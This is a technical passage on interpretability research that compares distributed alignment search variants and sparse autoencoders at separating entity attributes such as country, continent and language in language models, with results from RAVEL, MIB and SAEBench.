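Once we have a feature for each attribute, we can swap each feature and record how the other attributes change. Huang and colleagues did this for the six city attributes in Llama2-7B. With DAS, swapping the feature for any attribute also tended to change the continent and the time zone. Swapping the continent feature changed the time zone 62% of the time, perhaps partly because both answers often contain the continent's name. MDAS largely removed these side effects, so not every feature that can change a city's attributes in this model has them.

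Country and language remained entangled under all five methods (DBM, DAS, the multi-task versions of both, and the adversarial probe), as did latitude and longitude. Language and continent could be separated. Because the five methods have different training objectives, their shared failure suggests that the difficulty lies in the model, as Huang and colleagues conclude. This evidence isn't decisive, because all five look for coordinates or linear subspaces at a single token. If the model represented a city's language partly at another token, or in a non-linear form, they would all miss it.

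The results also depended on the layer. In the early layers, MDAS could fit a country feature to the training cities, but swapping that feature had little effect for cities outside the training set. From layer 8, the cause score was fairly high. The isolation score rose from about 50% at layer 8 to about 80% at layer 16, where the disentanglement score peaked. Huang and colleagues interpret this as attributes gradually separating as the model processes the city's name.

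DAS did reach 95% in the early layers of GPT-2 small, but Chaudhary and Geiger's test was easier, with only two attributes and no unseen cities or multi-token names. The early layers of Llama2-7B must also combine the pieces of a name like "Paris" before the model can represent the city and its country. This could explain why a feature fitted to some cities in those layers doesn't work for others, though none of these experiments tested it directly.

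### What the researcher has to supply

All of these methods rely on the researcher's guess about which variable the network uses, and a low score may mean either that the network lacks the variable or that the search missed it. Researchers can respond by testing several hypotheses. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) did this with Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model that correctly judged whether a price lay between two bounds 85% of the time. Features for "the price is above the lower bound" reached an interchange intervention accuracy of at least 85%. Features for the midpoint of the two bounds, which a different algorithm would use, peaked at around 72%, compared with about 60% for random rotations.

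A middling score can also point to a variable that the hypothesis left out. *Bucketing the Good Apples* trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(*p* and *q*) or *r*", where each letter stands for a simple comparison. When DAS was applied to the final answer alone, it found a subspace at an earlier token with an accuracy of about 78%. The paper then grouped inputs by whether swaps between them worked in both directions. "*p* and *q*" was always false in one group, where the answer therefore depended on *r* alone, and always true in the other. This suggested "*p* and *q*" as a missing variable, and DAS then found a location for it with nearly perfect accuracy. The researcher still has to recognise what the inputs in each group have in common, which is easier in a logic puzzle than in ordinary text.

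A table of facts about cities can supply thousands of labelled pairs, but pairs for variables inside a calculation need more care. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searches for the carry in four-digit problems. Its pairs differ in the carry entering one column but match in the preceding digit of the answer and in the carry leaving the column, so a correct swap changes exactly one digit. The experiment used 1,024 such pairs for training and 320 others for tuning and testing.

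Lastly, DAS requires researchers to choose which layer and token to search and how large a subspace to use. Huang and colleagues searched only the last token of the entity's name, but with 32 layers and four subspace sizes, a full grid would still require 128 training runs per attribute. Mueller and colleagues searched every layer at a few tokens they picked by hand. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, a 2025 paper on more flexible versions of DAS, also sets the subspace size before training.

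Wu and colleagues removed the search over *k* with Boundless DAS. It learns a full rotation and a boundary *b*, and swaps the rotated coordinates before the boundary. As in DBM, the boundary is soft at first and sharpens as a temperature falls. In principle, plain DAS on a vector of 1,024 numbers needs a separate run for each *k* from 1 to 1,024, while Boundless DAS needs only one. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses Boundless DAS for this reason.

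Researchers still have to choose the layer and token. Wu and colleagues trained at seven layers and at every token from the price onwards, with three random starts each, and reported the best start. The carry experiment screened four layers and two positions. A feature with a learned boundary can also be large. For the carry, which is either 0 or 1, the selected subspaces took up 2,137 and 2,102 of the 4,096 dimensions in two versions of the model. That is about half the space, so the method located the carry only loosely.

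### Predicting the location from a description

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of token. It trains a second network, a hypernetwork, that takes a description such as "the country of a city" and outputs an intervention on the model under study. The hypernetwork also has access to the model's hidden vectors for the base and source prompts, and it scores every pairing of a base token with a source token. Given the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it should pair "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", with "Paris".

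It also turns the description into a vector *v*, which it uses to reflect a fixed set of perpendicular directions:

*R* = *R*′(*I* − 2*vv*ᵀ/*v*ᵀ*v*)

Reflecting the directions keeps them perpendicular, so each concept gets a valid subspace without needing its own matrix. During training, the pairing is soft and can blend several tokens. At test time, the method keeps a pair only if each token is the other's best match.

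Sun and colleagues compared HyperDAS with MDAS on all of RAVEL's entity types, using Llama3-8B. MDAS always intervened at the last token of the entity's name.

| Method | Cities: cause | Cities: isolation | Disentanglement, all types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDAS | 55.8% | 77.9% | 76.0% |
| HyperDAS, one per entity type | 70.8% | 93.9% | 84.7% |
| HyperDAS, one for all types | 58.8% | 90.5% | 80.7% |

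The cause score rose from 74% to 93% for verbs but barely changed for Nobel laureates and occupations. Training the hypernetwork for one epoch to locate a city's country took about 2.4 times as much computation as training MDAS. But one hypernetwork can handle every attribute, so handling all 23 at once took 68 gigabytes of memory, compared with 110 for MDAS. Sun and colleagues still had to choose the layer and the size of the subspace. They used 128 dimensions, and both methods did best around layer 15.

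A system this flexible can also score well without locating anything. If the hypernetwork could detect which attribute the base prompt is about, it could make an effective swap when that attribute matched the target and do nothing otherwise. It would then score highly on both cause and isolation without a feature specific to the attribute. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding that part of the prompt from the hypernetwork. They also penalised pairings that spread one source token over many base tokens, which had worked well in training but failed once each token could be paired with only one other.

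Some of its remaining choices are odd. In late layers it often edited punctuation in prompts written as structured data, where nobody had previously found attributes of cities. For cities with three-token names, it read the attribute from the last token of the source name at least 95% of the time, but tended to write it into the second-last token of the base name. Sun and colleagues note that if a concept has one location, it should be read and set in the same place. They therefore trained a version that treats the base and source alike. Its average score was 76.9%, hardly better than MDAS, but nearly all of the drop came from verbs. On cities the symmetric version scored about 84%, slightly above the original, so at least there the advantage over MDAS doesn't depend on reading and writing in different places.

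HyperDAS, like DAS, can only find linear features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. It reports that the one team to enter the track for locating variables improved on the existing methods by using low-dimensional and non-linear featurisers.

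## Learning a dictionary by reconstruction and choosing latents from it

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before they decide which concept to look for. They train it on unlabeled hidden vectors, usually collected while the language model processes ordinary text. They hope that some of the directions the SAE learns will match concepts the language model uses, including ones nobody would have thought to test for.

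For a hidden vector *x*, an SAE works in two steps:

1. The encoder computes a code with one number, or latent, per direction: *f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *a*). Here *W* is a learned matrix, *a* and *b* are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each latent by its direction and adds up the results: *x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*.

The directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on make up the dictionary. Training adjusts them together with *W*, *a* and *b* to minimise

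Loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second grows with every active latent, so it pushes most latents to zero. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

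The code is normally much longer than the vector. For Llama2-7B's vectors of 4,096 numbers, Huang and colleagues used 16,384 latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 for Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Learning a DAS subspace took under a minute, but each subspace is learned for one concept, while researchers can search the same dictionary for any number of concepts.

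### What the variants change

The penalty on the sum of the latents also makes them too small. If a latent has the right direction and its correct value is *t*, the loss (*t* − *f*)² + λ*f* is lowest when the latent's value *f* is *t* − λ/2. Several variants avoid this by controlling which latents are active without penalising their size.

| Variant | What it changes |
| --- | --- |
| ReLU | Nothing: this is the standard design above |
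| TopK | Keeps only the *k* largest latents for each vector |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so some vectors can use more than *k* and others fewer |
| JumpReLU | Gives each latent a learned threshold and sets it to zero below that threshold |
| Matryoshka | Requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the vector alone, then larger and larger parts |
| End-to-end | Adds a loss term for how much the model's output changes when the reconstruction replaces the vector |

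Some of these changes can be combined. The Matryoshka SAEs that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested also use BatchTopK, for example.

Developers mostly compare variants by how well they reconstruct at a given number of active latents. Besides the squared error, a common measure is the share of the model's predictive ability that survives:

Loss recovered = (*H*₀ − *H*\*) / (*H*₀ − *H*)

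*H* is the model's ordinary prediction loss, *H*\* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the hidden vector, and *H*₀ is its loss when zeros replace it. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 10.0, the SAE recovers (10.0 − 3.2)/(10.0 − 3.0), or 97%. SAEs with the same squared error can differ on this measure. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that, with 128 active latents and the same squared error, TopK SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions.

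Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction with few latents necessary but not sufficient. In their tests, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than other variants but separated concepts better.

### No concept appears in the objective

The loss contains hidden vectors, reconstructions and latents, but nothing about continents or languages. The two-neuron network from the start shows how much this can matter. Suppose its cities cover all four combinations of continent and language, so their vectors are (0, 1.41), (0, −1.41), (1.41, 0) and (−1.41, 0). Now compare two dictionaries with four directions each:

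- One has directions for Europe, Asia, French and Japanese. It reconstructs Paris exactly with two active latents, Europe and French, each equal to 1.
- The other has one direction for each combination. It reconstructs Paris exactly with a single latent of 1.41, for "European and French-speaking".

Both dictionaries have zero error, but the penalty is 2λ for the dictionary of separate concepts and 1.41λ for the dictionary of combinations, so the objective favours the combinations. With that dictionary, no choice of latents to swap will change Paris's continent to Tokyo's while keeping Paris's language. Swapping only one of the two relevant latents gives the vector (0, 0), and swapping both gives Tokyo.

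Real networks are less extreme because they represent many more concepts. Ten independent yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, so a dictionary of limited size can't give every combination its own latent, but 20 latents would be enough to represent the concepts separately. However, Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent, and we would learn nothing from this about how the model organises its information.

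Even if a dictionary does contain a direction for "continent", researchers still have to pick it out, using information that the SAE never had.

### Ways of picking latents

One way to choose latents is to train a classifier to predict an attribute from the code, as RAVEL does. A penalty drives most of the classifier's weights to zero, and the latents with weights above a threshold become the feature. Karvonen and colleagues use a simpler method in their sparse probing test, which measures whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. They compare each latent's average value on texts with and without the concept, take the *k* latents whose averages differ most, and train a classifier on those alone. Both methods need concept labels and, like other probes, may pick latents that merely correlate with the concept.

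Another option is to train a mask with DBM over latents instead of neurons, as Chaudhary and Geiger, MIB, and SAEBench did. For its version of RAVEL, SAEBench trains the mask on 7,000 examples. The answer should change after the swap in half of them and stay the same in the other half. MIB uses about 30,000 examples for its version.

An SAE with a trained mask gets the same kind of supervision as DAS, but the labels can't change the directions in its dictionary. Chaudhary and Geiger note that an SAE could match DAS if its directions spanned the subspaces DAS finds.

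A mask can also select many latents, rather than a few that a person could name. With OpenAI's SAE at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, about 2% of the latents were active for a typical city, and Chaudhary and Geiger's country mask swapped roughly 70% of those. Their loss had no term to keep the mask small.

A third option, gradient attribution, estimates what would happen to the output if each latent changed. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use it to find the latents behind a given behaviour. One of their examples is the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the measure *m* = log *P*("are") − log *P*("is"). Running the model once for every latent would take too long, so they approximate:

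Estimated effect of latent *i* = (∂*m*/∂*fᵢ*) × (*fᵢ* on "The teachers" − *fᵢ* on "The teacher")

If *m* rises by 0.2 for each unit of a latent, and the latent goes from 0 to 3 when the noun becomes plural, the estimated effect is 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every latent at once. But the gradient describes only small changes. If a latent affects *m* only above 1, its gradient at 0 is zero and the estimate misses its effect. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most of the network but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values.

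Attribution can also work without pairs. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's final layer to detect a concept such as positive sentiment. They multiplied each latent's value by the gradient of the classifier's output and picked the latent with the highest average product. They used this score instead of correlation with the label because earlier work had found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output.

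| Way of picking | What the researcher supplies | Why a latent is chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probe | Concept labels | It helps predict the concept |
| Trained mask | Pairs of inputs with the output expected after a swap | Swapping it with the other chosen latents gives the expected outputs |
| Gradient attribution | A measure of the output, with contrasting pairs or labelled examples | A small change to it should move the measure |

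RAVEL's results nevertheless list the SAE's supervision as "None", which is true only of the dictionary. Huang and colleagues chose even the dictionary's training data with the test in mind. They collected 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, each mentioning an entity from the training set, and trained the SAE on vectors from the place in the network where they would later intervene. MIB, by contrast, uses public SAEs trained on general text.

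How the latents are chosen also affects what a low score means. When a probe selects them, a failed swap could mean that the dictionary has no suitable latents, or that the probe selected ones the model doesn't use. A trained mask makes the second explanation less likely, because its training examples have the same form as the test. The mask could still miss a good set of latents if the optimisation went badly.

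### When reconstruction damages the model

An SAE loses part of the vector even before any swap, unlike the rotation in DAS. In SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a small language model, the reconstruction error accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance in the hidden vectors. A JumpReLU SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained for Gemma-2-2B left 15% of the variance unexplained with about 160 active latents.

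Such figures don't measure whether the lost part matters for a given task. Chaudhary and Geiger tested this in GPT-2 small by replacing the vector at the city's token with its reconstruction, without swapping anything, and asking for the city's country or continent. They kept only cities the model knew, so the score with the original vector was 100%. They compared four public SAEs: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard ReLU SAE by Joseph Bloom, and two end-to-end SAEs from Apollo Research. One of the Apollo SAEs was also trained to preserve the hidden vectors of later layers.

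| SAE | Layer 1: country, continent | Layer 5: country, continent | Layer 9: country, continent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 95%, 95% | 88%, 90% | 91%, 96% |
| Bloom | 56%, 47% | 77%, 86% | 67%, 51% |
| Apollo, end-to-end | 67%, 35% | 84%, 76% | 95%, 95% |
| Apollo, end-to-end with later layers | 1%, 0% | 83%, 61% | 88%, 91% |

At layer 1, the model kept almost all of its knowledge with OpenAI's SAE, about half with Bloom's, and practically none with one of Apollo's. This limits any swap that relies on the reconstruction. Even with a perfect country feature in Bloom's SAE at layer 1, the model would get the continent wrong about half the time after the swap, and the test would count this as a failure to isolate the country.

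An SAE's reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much of the model's knowledge is lost. On country prompts at layer 1, the squared error was 551 for Bloom's SAE and about 2,246 for the first Apollo SAE, yet the model kept more of its knowledge of countries with Apollo's. At layer 5, the second Apollo SAE had more than three times the error of OpenAI's but preserved nearly as much knowledge of countries. Chaudhary and Geiger take this as weak evidence that end-to-end training helps to preserve the information the model uses. But it clearly didn't preserve facts about cities at layer 1. One possible reason is that the training loss averages over ordinary text, where few predictions depend on a city's country, so an SAE could lose those facts with little increase in the loss.

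The near-zero result is also hard to reconcile with another from the same experiments. When Chaudhary and Geiger swapped country latents in that SAE at layer 1, the model gave the source city's country 86% of the time, which shouldn't happen if the SAE destroys all knowledge of countries. Perhaps training the mask produced mixtures of two cities' codes that the model could use even though it couldn't use either city's reconstruction, or perhaps the two tests treated the reconstruction error differently. Chaudhary and Geiger don't explain the gap, so the near-zero figure for this SAE deserves less weight than the other three.

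High scores in late layers need careful interpretation for a different reason. At layer 11, Bloom's SAE had a squared error of about 847,000 on country prompts, about 1,500 times its error at layer 1, yet the model still answered every question correctly. Layer 11 is the last layer of GPT-2 small, so no later attention step uses the vector at the city's token, and replacing that vector with any other would not have changed the answer.

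### Adding the error back

The usual remedy is to compute the error on the base input and add it to the edited reconstruction:

edited *h* = decoder(edited code) + [base *h* − decoder(base code)]

If the code doesn't change, the two decoder terms cancel and the model receives its original vector, so the SAE can no longer do damage before the swap. Because the decoder only adds up directions, the formula simplifies to

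edited *h* = base *h* + Σ (source *fᵢ* − base *fᵢ*) *dᵢ*

where the sum covers only the chosen latents. The swap now changes the vector along their directions and leaves everything else alone.

However, everything else includes whatever the SAE failed to capture about the target concept. Suppose Paris's continent has the value +1 in the hidden vector and Tokyo's has −1, and the SAE reconstructs 70% of each. Swapping the right latents gives −0.7, but Paris's reconstruction error adds +0.3, so the result is −0.4, a weaker signal for Asia. If the SAE captured only 40%, the result would be −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2, and the edited vector would still point to Europe even though the right latents were swapped.

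This may explain why Karvonen and colleagues found that adding the error lowered SAEBench's RAVEL scores, often reducing the disentanglement score by about 0.02. This drop is small but larger than the measurement noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's RAVEL test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B with different random seeds, and estimated that a gap of 0.004 between two single runs would already be reliable. Because adding the error lowers the scores, Karvonen and colleagues leave it out for RAVEL, though they add it in some of their other tests. Mueller and colleagues include it in every SAE intervention in MIB, so SAEBench and MIB scores are not directly comparable, even for the same SAE.

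Adding the error back also does not show what the error contains. Marks and colleagues treat the error as a component of the network and measure its contribution to the output. In their study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 components, counting both latents and errors, accounted for most of the model's performance. When they removed the residual stream errors, performance fell sharply, and adding more latents could not fully restore it. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm. Some of the information the model uses for agreement must therefore lie in the part of the residual stream that the SAEs did not reconstruct, so choosing latents cannot capture it.

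## Comparisons on the attributes of an entity

Three studies have tested SAE latents and DAS subspaces with the same swaps on facts about entities, and methods in the DAS family scored highest in all three. What we can conclude about SAEs from these results depends on how each study chose the latents and on how a feature that separates nothing would have scored on the same test.

### RAVEL on Llama2-7B

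Huang and colleagues published the oldest comparison in 2024, together with RAVEL. They tested seven methods and a whole-vector swap on Llama2-7B, and used development data to choose the size of each feature. The disentanglement scores below are averages over the five entity types.

| Method | Supervision | Held-out entities | Held-out templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole vector | None | 40.5% | 39.5% |
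| Principal component analysis | None | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | None | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DBM | Counterfactual | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task DBM | Counterfactual | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | Counterfactual | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | Counterfactual | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Scores broadly rise with supervision. The SAE's disentanglement score of 48.6% is about what swapping nothing would get, so it doesn't show that the SAE half succeeded. Llama2-7B gets about 95% of these facts right, so swapping nothing would get an isolation score of about 95%. Its disentanglement score would be about 48%, plus half the rate at which the two entities happen to share the target value.

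The separate scores for cities suggest that most of the SAE features were close to empty swaps. These are the results on held-out cities:

| Attribute | SAE: cause, isolation | MDAS: cause, isolation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continent | 15%, 83% | 69%, 92% |
| Country | 70%, 40% | 66%, 83% |
| Language | 5%, 92% | 52%, 86% |
| Latitude | 17%, 92% | 48%, 91% |
| Longitude | 21%, 93% | 46%, 93% |
| Time zone | 14%, 91% | 62%, 93% |

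Five of the six SAE features rarely changed their target attribute. The continent feature's cause score of 15% is roughly what you would get without swapping anything, given that there are six continents. Only the country feature had a large effect, and it also disturbed the other attributes 60% of the time. The results for verbs were similar. Swapping the SAE feature for a verb's definition changed the definition in under 4% of cases. Swapping the past-tense feature changed the past tense in 87% of cases, but its isolation score was only 15%.

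The tuning procedure may explain this, because Huang and colleagues kept whichever feature size gave the highest disentanglement score. If no choice of latents separates an attribute from the others, a feature that does almost nothing can score as well as any other, so tuning may well select it. The same thing happened with neurons. For the size of a held-out object, the DBM feature changed the answer in 2% of swaps and the SAE feature in 3%.

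The averages also hide large differences between entity types. These are the disentanglement scores on held-out entities:

| Method | Cities | Nobel laureates | Verbs | Objects | Occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 52.8% | 48.2% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 41.1% |
| DBM | 56.8% | 57.8% | 43.4% | 54.4% | 48.3% |
| DAS | 62.1% | 55.5% | 51.8% | 61.1% | 51.8% |
| MDAS | 73.4% | 60.8% | 49.5% | 60.9% | 56.0% |

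MDAS beat the SAE by 21 points on cities but by only one point on verbs, where MDAS features had little effect, with an average cause score of 9%. Each verb has its own past tense, so a feature tested on held-out verbs must transfer values that never occurred in training, whereas held-out cities are on the same six continents as the training cities. Plain DAS did change the past tense of held-out verbs in 92% of swaps, but its isolation score was 12%, so it was probably moving most of the model's information about the verb. No method changed the birth year of held-out laureates more than 2.3% of the time. MDAS therefore separates some attributes well in this model, mainly those of cities, and others hardly at all.

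The neurons beat the SAE by 3.6 points on held-out entities, but the table doesn't show whether the SAE's dictionary or the choice of latents caused the gap. DBM picked the neurons by training on swaps, whereas a classifier trained on attribute labels picked the SAE's latents. The SAE's nine-point lead over the principal components comes from a fairer comparison of two unsupervised featurisers, because the same kind of classifier picked the features for both. However, the principal components mostly scored best when the feature was as large as possible, which made the swap resemble a whole-vector swap.

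For the country of a city, where the classifier did find latents with a strong effect, the SAE and DBM scored nearly the same. The SAE feature had a cause score of 70% and an isolation score of 40%, while DBM's neurons had 71% and 45%. Huang and colleagues also trained the SAE on little data by later standards. They used 100,000 sentences per entity type, while the SAEs in SAEBench were trained on 500 million tokens, according to *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025). The result is weak evidence about what a well-trained SAE with well-chosen latents could do.

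### Country against continent in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger removed the difference in selection. They trained a DBM mask on every feature space, using 70% of their swaps for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. For DAS, they learned the rotation and the mask together. The test covered only 40 cities and two attributes, and used four public SAEs. The results at layer 1 were:

| Feature space | Country feature: country changes, continent stays | Continent feature: continent changes, country stays | Disentanglement: country, continent |
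| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 96%, 46% | 48%, 97% | 71%, 72% |
| DAS | 94%, 93% | 94%, 99% | 94%, 96% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95%, 51% | 49%, 97% | 73%, 73% |
| Bloom SAE | 49%, 36% | 37%, 52% | 43%, 45% |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 84%, 24% | 24%, 81% | 54%, 52% |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with later layers | 86%, 33% | 32%, 82% | 59%, 57% |

The ranking was similar at layer 5. DAS scored 94% for the country and 96% for the continent, neurons scored 73% and 72%, OpenAI's SAE scored 70% for both, and the other three scored between 39% and 64%.

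The DAS result helps interpret the low scores of the other methods, including SAEs. It shows that country and continent can be changed separately in GPT-2 small for these cities, so the scores are not low because the model stores the two inseparably. The DAS rotation neither adds information to the hidden vector nor removes any, and the later layers stay frozen. So if swapping a subspace changes the country but not the continent, the later layers must be able to respond to the two separately. One successful pair of subspaces is enough to show this, however much training it took to find them, but a failed search would not have shown that no such subspaces exist.

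It is less clear how far this generalises, because the training and test swaps involve the same 40 cities and GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional hidden vectors gave DAS many directions in which to fit them. The subspaces were also large, with the country feature taking up 76% of the dimensions and the continent feature 21%, or 97% together. The country feature may therefore be little more than everything outside the continent feature. The test allows this because the continent is the only attribute that has to stay the same.

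Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the best SAE matches neurons but doesn't beat them. The figures suggest a less flattering reading for both, which is that neither separated the two attributes at all. The neuron mask swapped 89% of the neurons for the country and 12% for the continent, which is close to swapping everything in one case and nothing in the other. Suppose that 47% of the city pairs share a continent:

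- Swapping everything to change the country would always succeed, and the continent would still be right 47% of the time.
- Swapping nothing to change the continent would give the expected continent 47% of the time, and the country would always stay the same.

Both would score (100% + 47%)/2, or about 73%, which is almost exactly what neurons and OpenAI's SAE scored. The SAE's masks were less extreme, at about 70% and 30% of the active latents, but they led to nearly the same accuracies. If this reading is right, the tie at 73% is weak evidence about which feature space is better, and DAS is the only method in the table that separated the attributes.

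The other three SAEs scored well below 73%, partly because their reconstructions lost much of the model's knowledge of cities. OpenAI's SAE scored more than 20 points below DAS even though its reconstruction preserved 95% of the knowledge at layer 1, so lost knowledge doesn't explain the gap. Either its latents don't align with the two attributes, or the mask failed to find the ones that do.

### Three attributes in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1

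In 2025, Mueller and colleagues repeated the comparison in MIB with two more capable models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and a third attribute. They tried to separate a city's country, continent and language. They kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly, which were about 70% for Gemma-2 and about 67% for Llama-3.1.

Mueller and colleagues searched every layer at the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt. DAS learned a subspace with an eighth of the dimensions of the residual stream. They trained masks for neurons, principal components and SAE latents on the same pairs of inputs. The SAEs came from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

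The table gives interchange intervention accuracy at the best layer, with the average over all layers in brackets.

| Model and method | Continent | Country | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2: DAS | 85% (75%) | 67% (57%) | 70% (62%) |
| Gemma-2: neurons | 71% (66%) | 65% (53%) | 58% (54%) |
| Gemma-2: principal components | 70% (63%) | 53% (47%) | 56% (50%) |
| Gemma-2: SAE | 72% (64%) | 56% (49%) | 59% (53%) |
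| Gemma-2: whole vector | 62% (48%) | 57% (49%) | 56% (45%) |
| Llama-3.1: DAS | 83% (75%) | 64% (58%) | 70% (63%) |
| Llama-3.1: neurons | 80% (68%) | 59% (53%) | 64% (58%) |
| Llama-3.1: principal components | 74% (62%) | 54% (48%) | 57% (53%) |
| Llama-3.1: SAE | 72% (64%) | 57% (50%) | 57% (55%) |
| Llama-3.1: whole vector | 62% (53%) | 53% (47%) | 57% (47%) |

DAS came first in all six cases, but its lead over neurons at the best layer varied widely, even within Gemma-2, from 2 points for the country to 14 points for the continent. SAE latents were one point ahead of neurons for the continent and language in Gemma-2, and 2 to 9 points behind in the other four cases. Averaged over layers, they were behind neurons in all six cases, by 1 to 4 points. Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best training settings for any method, so the smallest of these gaps probably mean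 little. Still, SAE latents were not clearly better units than neurons for this task in any of the results.

The whole-vector row is a more realistic baseline than 50%. A whole-vector swap can't separate one attribute from another, yet at its best layer it scored between 53% and 62%, presumably in part because some pairs of cities share the attribute. Over this baseline, the SAEs gained 10 points on the continent in both models, but at most 4 points on the country and language, and for the country in Gemma-2 they scored a point below it. DAS gained between 10 and 23 points.

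Even DAS separated the country only partly. Its best scores were 67% and 64%, far below the 94% it reached in GPT-2 small. The tests differ too much to conclude that the newer models entangle the attributes more, because MIB includes many more cities and also counts changes to the language as errors.

The source text affected both the score and the best location. When the source was a prompt about a different attribute, DAS best isolated the country attribute in Gemma-2 at layers 18 and 19, at the last token of the prompt. The other half of the sources were Wikipedia sentences that did not prompt for any attribute. With these, accuracy was generally lower, and the signal was clearest in the middle layers, at the last token of the city's name. A single score for "the country feature" therefore combines two tests with different best locations in the network.

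### Why newer SAE scores of 0.7 are not comparable

SAEs have improved since 2024, and their developers often report a RAVEL score from SAEBench, with scores around 0.7. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the 2024 table, because nearly everything except the name of the test and the basic formula has changed. Chanin measured 0.706 for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. This is higher than the 60.1% and 65.6% that MDAS scored on the two splits in the 2024 table, but it does not show that a general-purpose public SAE outperforms MDAS.

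The models differ, which can change scores a great deal. MDAS averaged 60% on Llama2-7B but 76% when Sun and colleagues used it as a baseline for HyperDAS on Llama3-8B. The method of selecting latents also differs. In 2024 a classifier picked them, whereas SAEBench trains a mask on swaps, half of which should leave the answer unchanged. This gives an SAE the kind of supervision that multi-task DBM had in the 2024 table. Scores from different sets of entities and attributes also have different starting points, as the 73% in GPT-2 small probably shows.

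MIB is a closer match, since it used the same language model and the same family of SAEs. Its scores of 72%, 56% and 59% for Gemma-2 average 62%, about eight points below Chanin's figure, even though MIB chose the best layer for each attribute and Chanin tested an SAE from a fixed layer. MIB adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after the swap, while SAEBench doesn't. Differences in the dictionaries, the data and the training of the masks may also contribute to the gap. To learn whether a new SAE has caught up with DAS or neurons, researchers would have to test all three on the same model, layer and swaps.

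SAEBench is more useful for comparing SAEs with one another. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs, and the Matryoshka design did best on RAVEL. But more recent work shows how hard it is to improve on a score of about 0.7:

- *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores for SAEs trained on whitened vectors, which are rescaled to vary equally in every direction. One configuration averaged 0.717 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Its cause score was 0.698 and its isolation score 0.736.
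- Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, added a penalty that discourages latents with similar directions from sharing the work of representing one concept. This reduced two common faults of SAEs: feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over several latents, and absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general concept. The RAVEL score, however, stayed close to that of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

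The whitened SAEs' lead of 0.011 over the Gemma Scope SAE is only slightly larger than the variation between their own training runs. Their lead on the cause score, 0.698 against 0.676, is even weaker evidence of a difference, because Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by 0.075 on that score before the gap is reliable. When Chanin tested four variants of the Matryoshka design, a different variant had the highest cause score with each of three training seeds, though the overall RAVEL score did distinguish the variants to some extent.

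The result from Jin and colleagues is harder to explain if splitting and absorption are what limit SAEs' performance on RAVEL. The trained mask may already compensate for splitting by selecting all the latents that share a concept. Or the faults that Jin and colleagues corrected may not be the ones that prevent SAEs from separating attributes such as country and language.

### Whether the comparison is fair

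The main objection to these comparisons is that DAS is trained on the attribute being tested, such as country, while an SAE learns its dictionary with no information about which attributes will be tested. Researchers on the supervised side largely accept this. Mueller and colleagues write that it is unsurprising that DAS ranks first, because only DAS learns its features from the causal model. Both they and Chaudhary and Geiger call DAS a "skyline", meaning that it shows what is possible and is not a competitor on equal terms.

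In MIB, the SAE's mask and the DAS subspace learn from the same pairs and the same expected answers, so a weaker SAE result cannot be explained by not knowing which latents to pick. But DAS still has much more freedom to fit the task. For Llama-3.1, it learns 512 directions of 4,096 numbers each, about 2.1 million numbers in all, and can point them anywhere. The mask can only choose among latents already in the SAE's dictionary.

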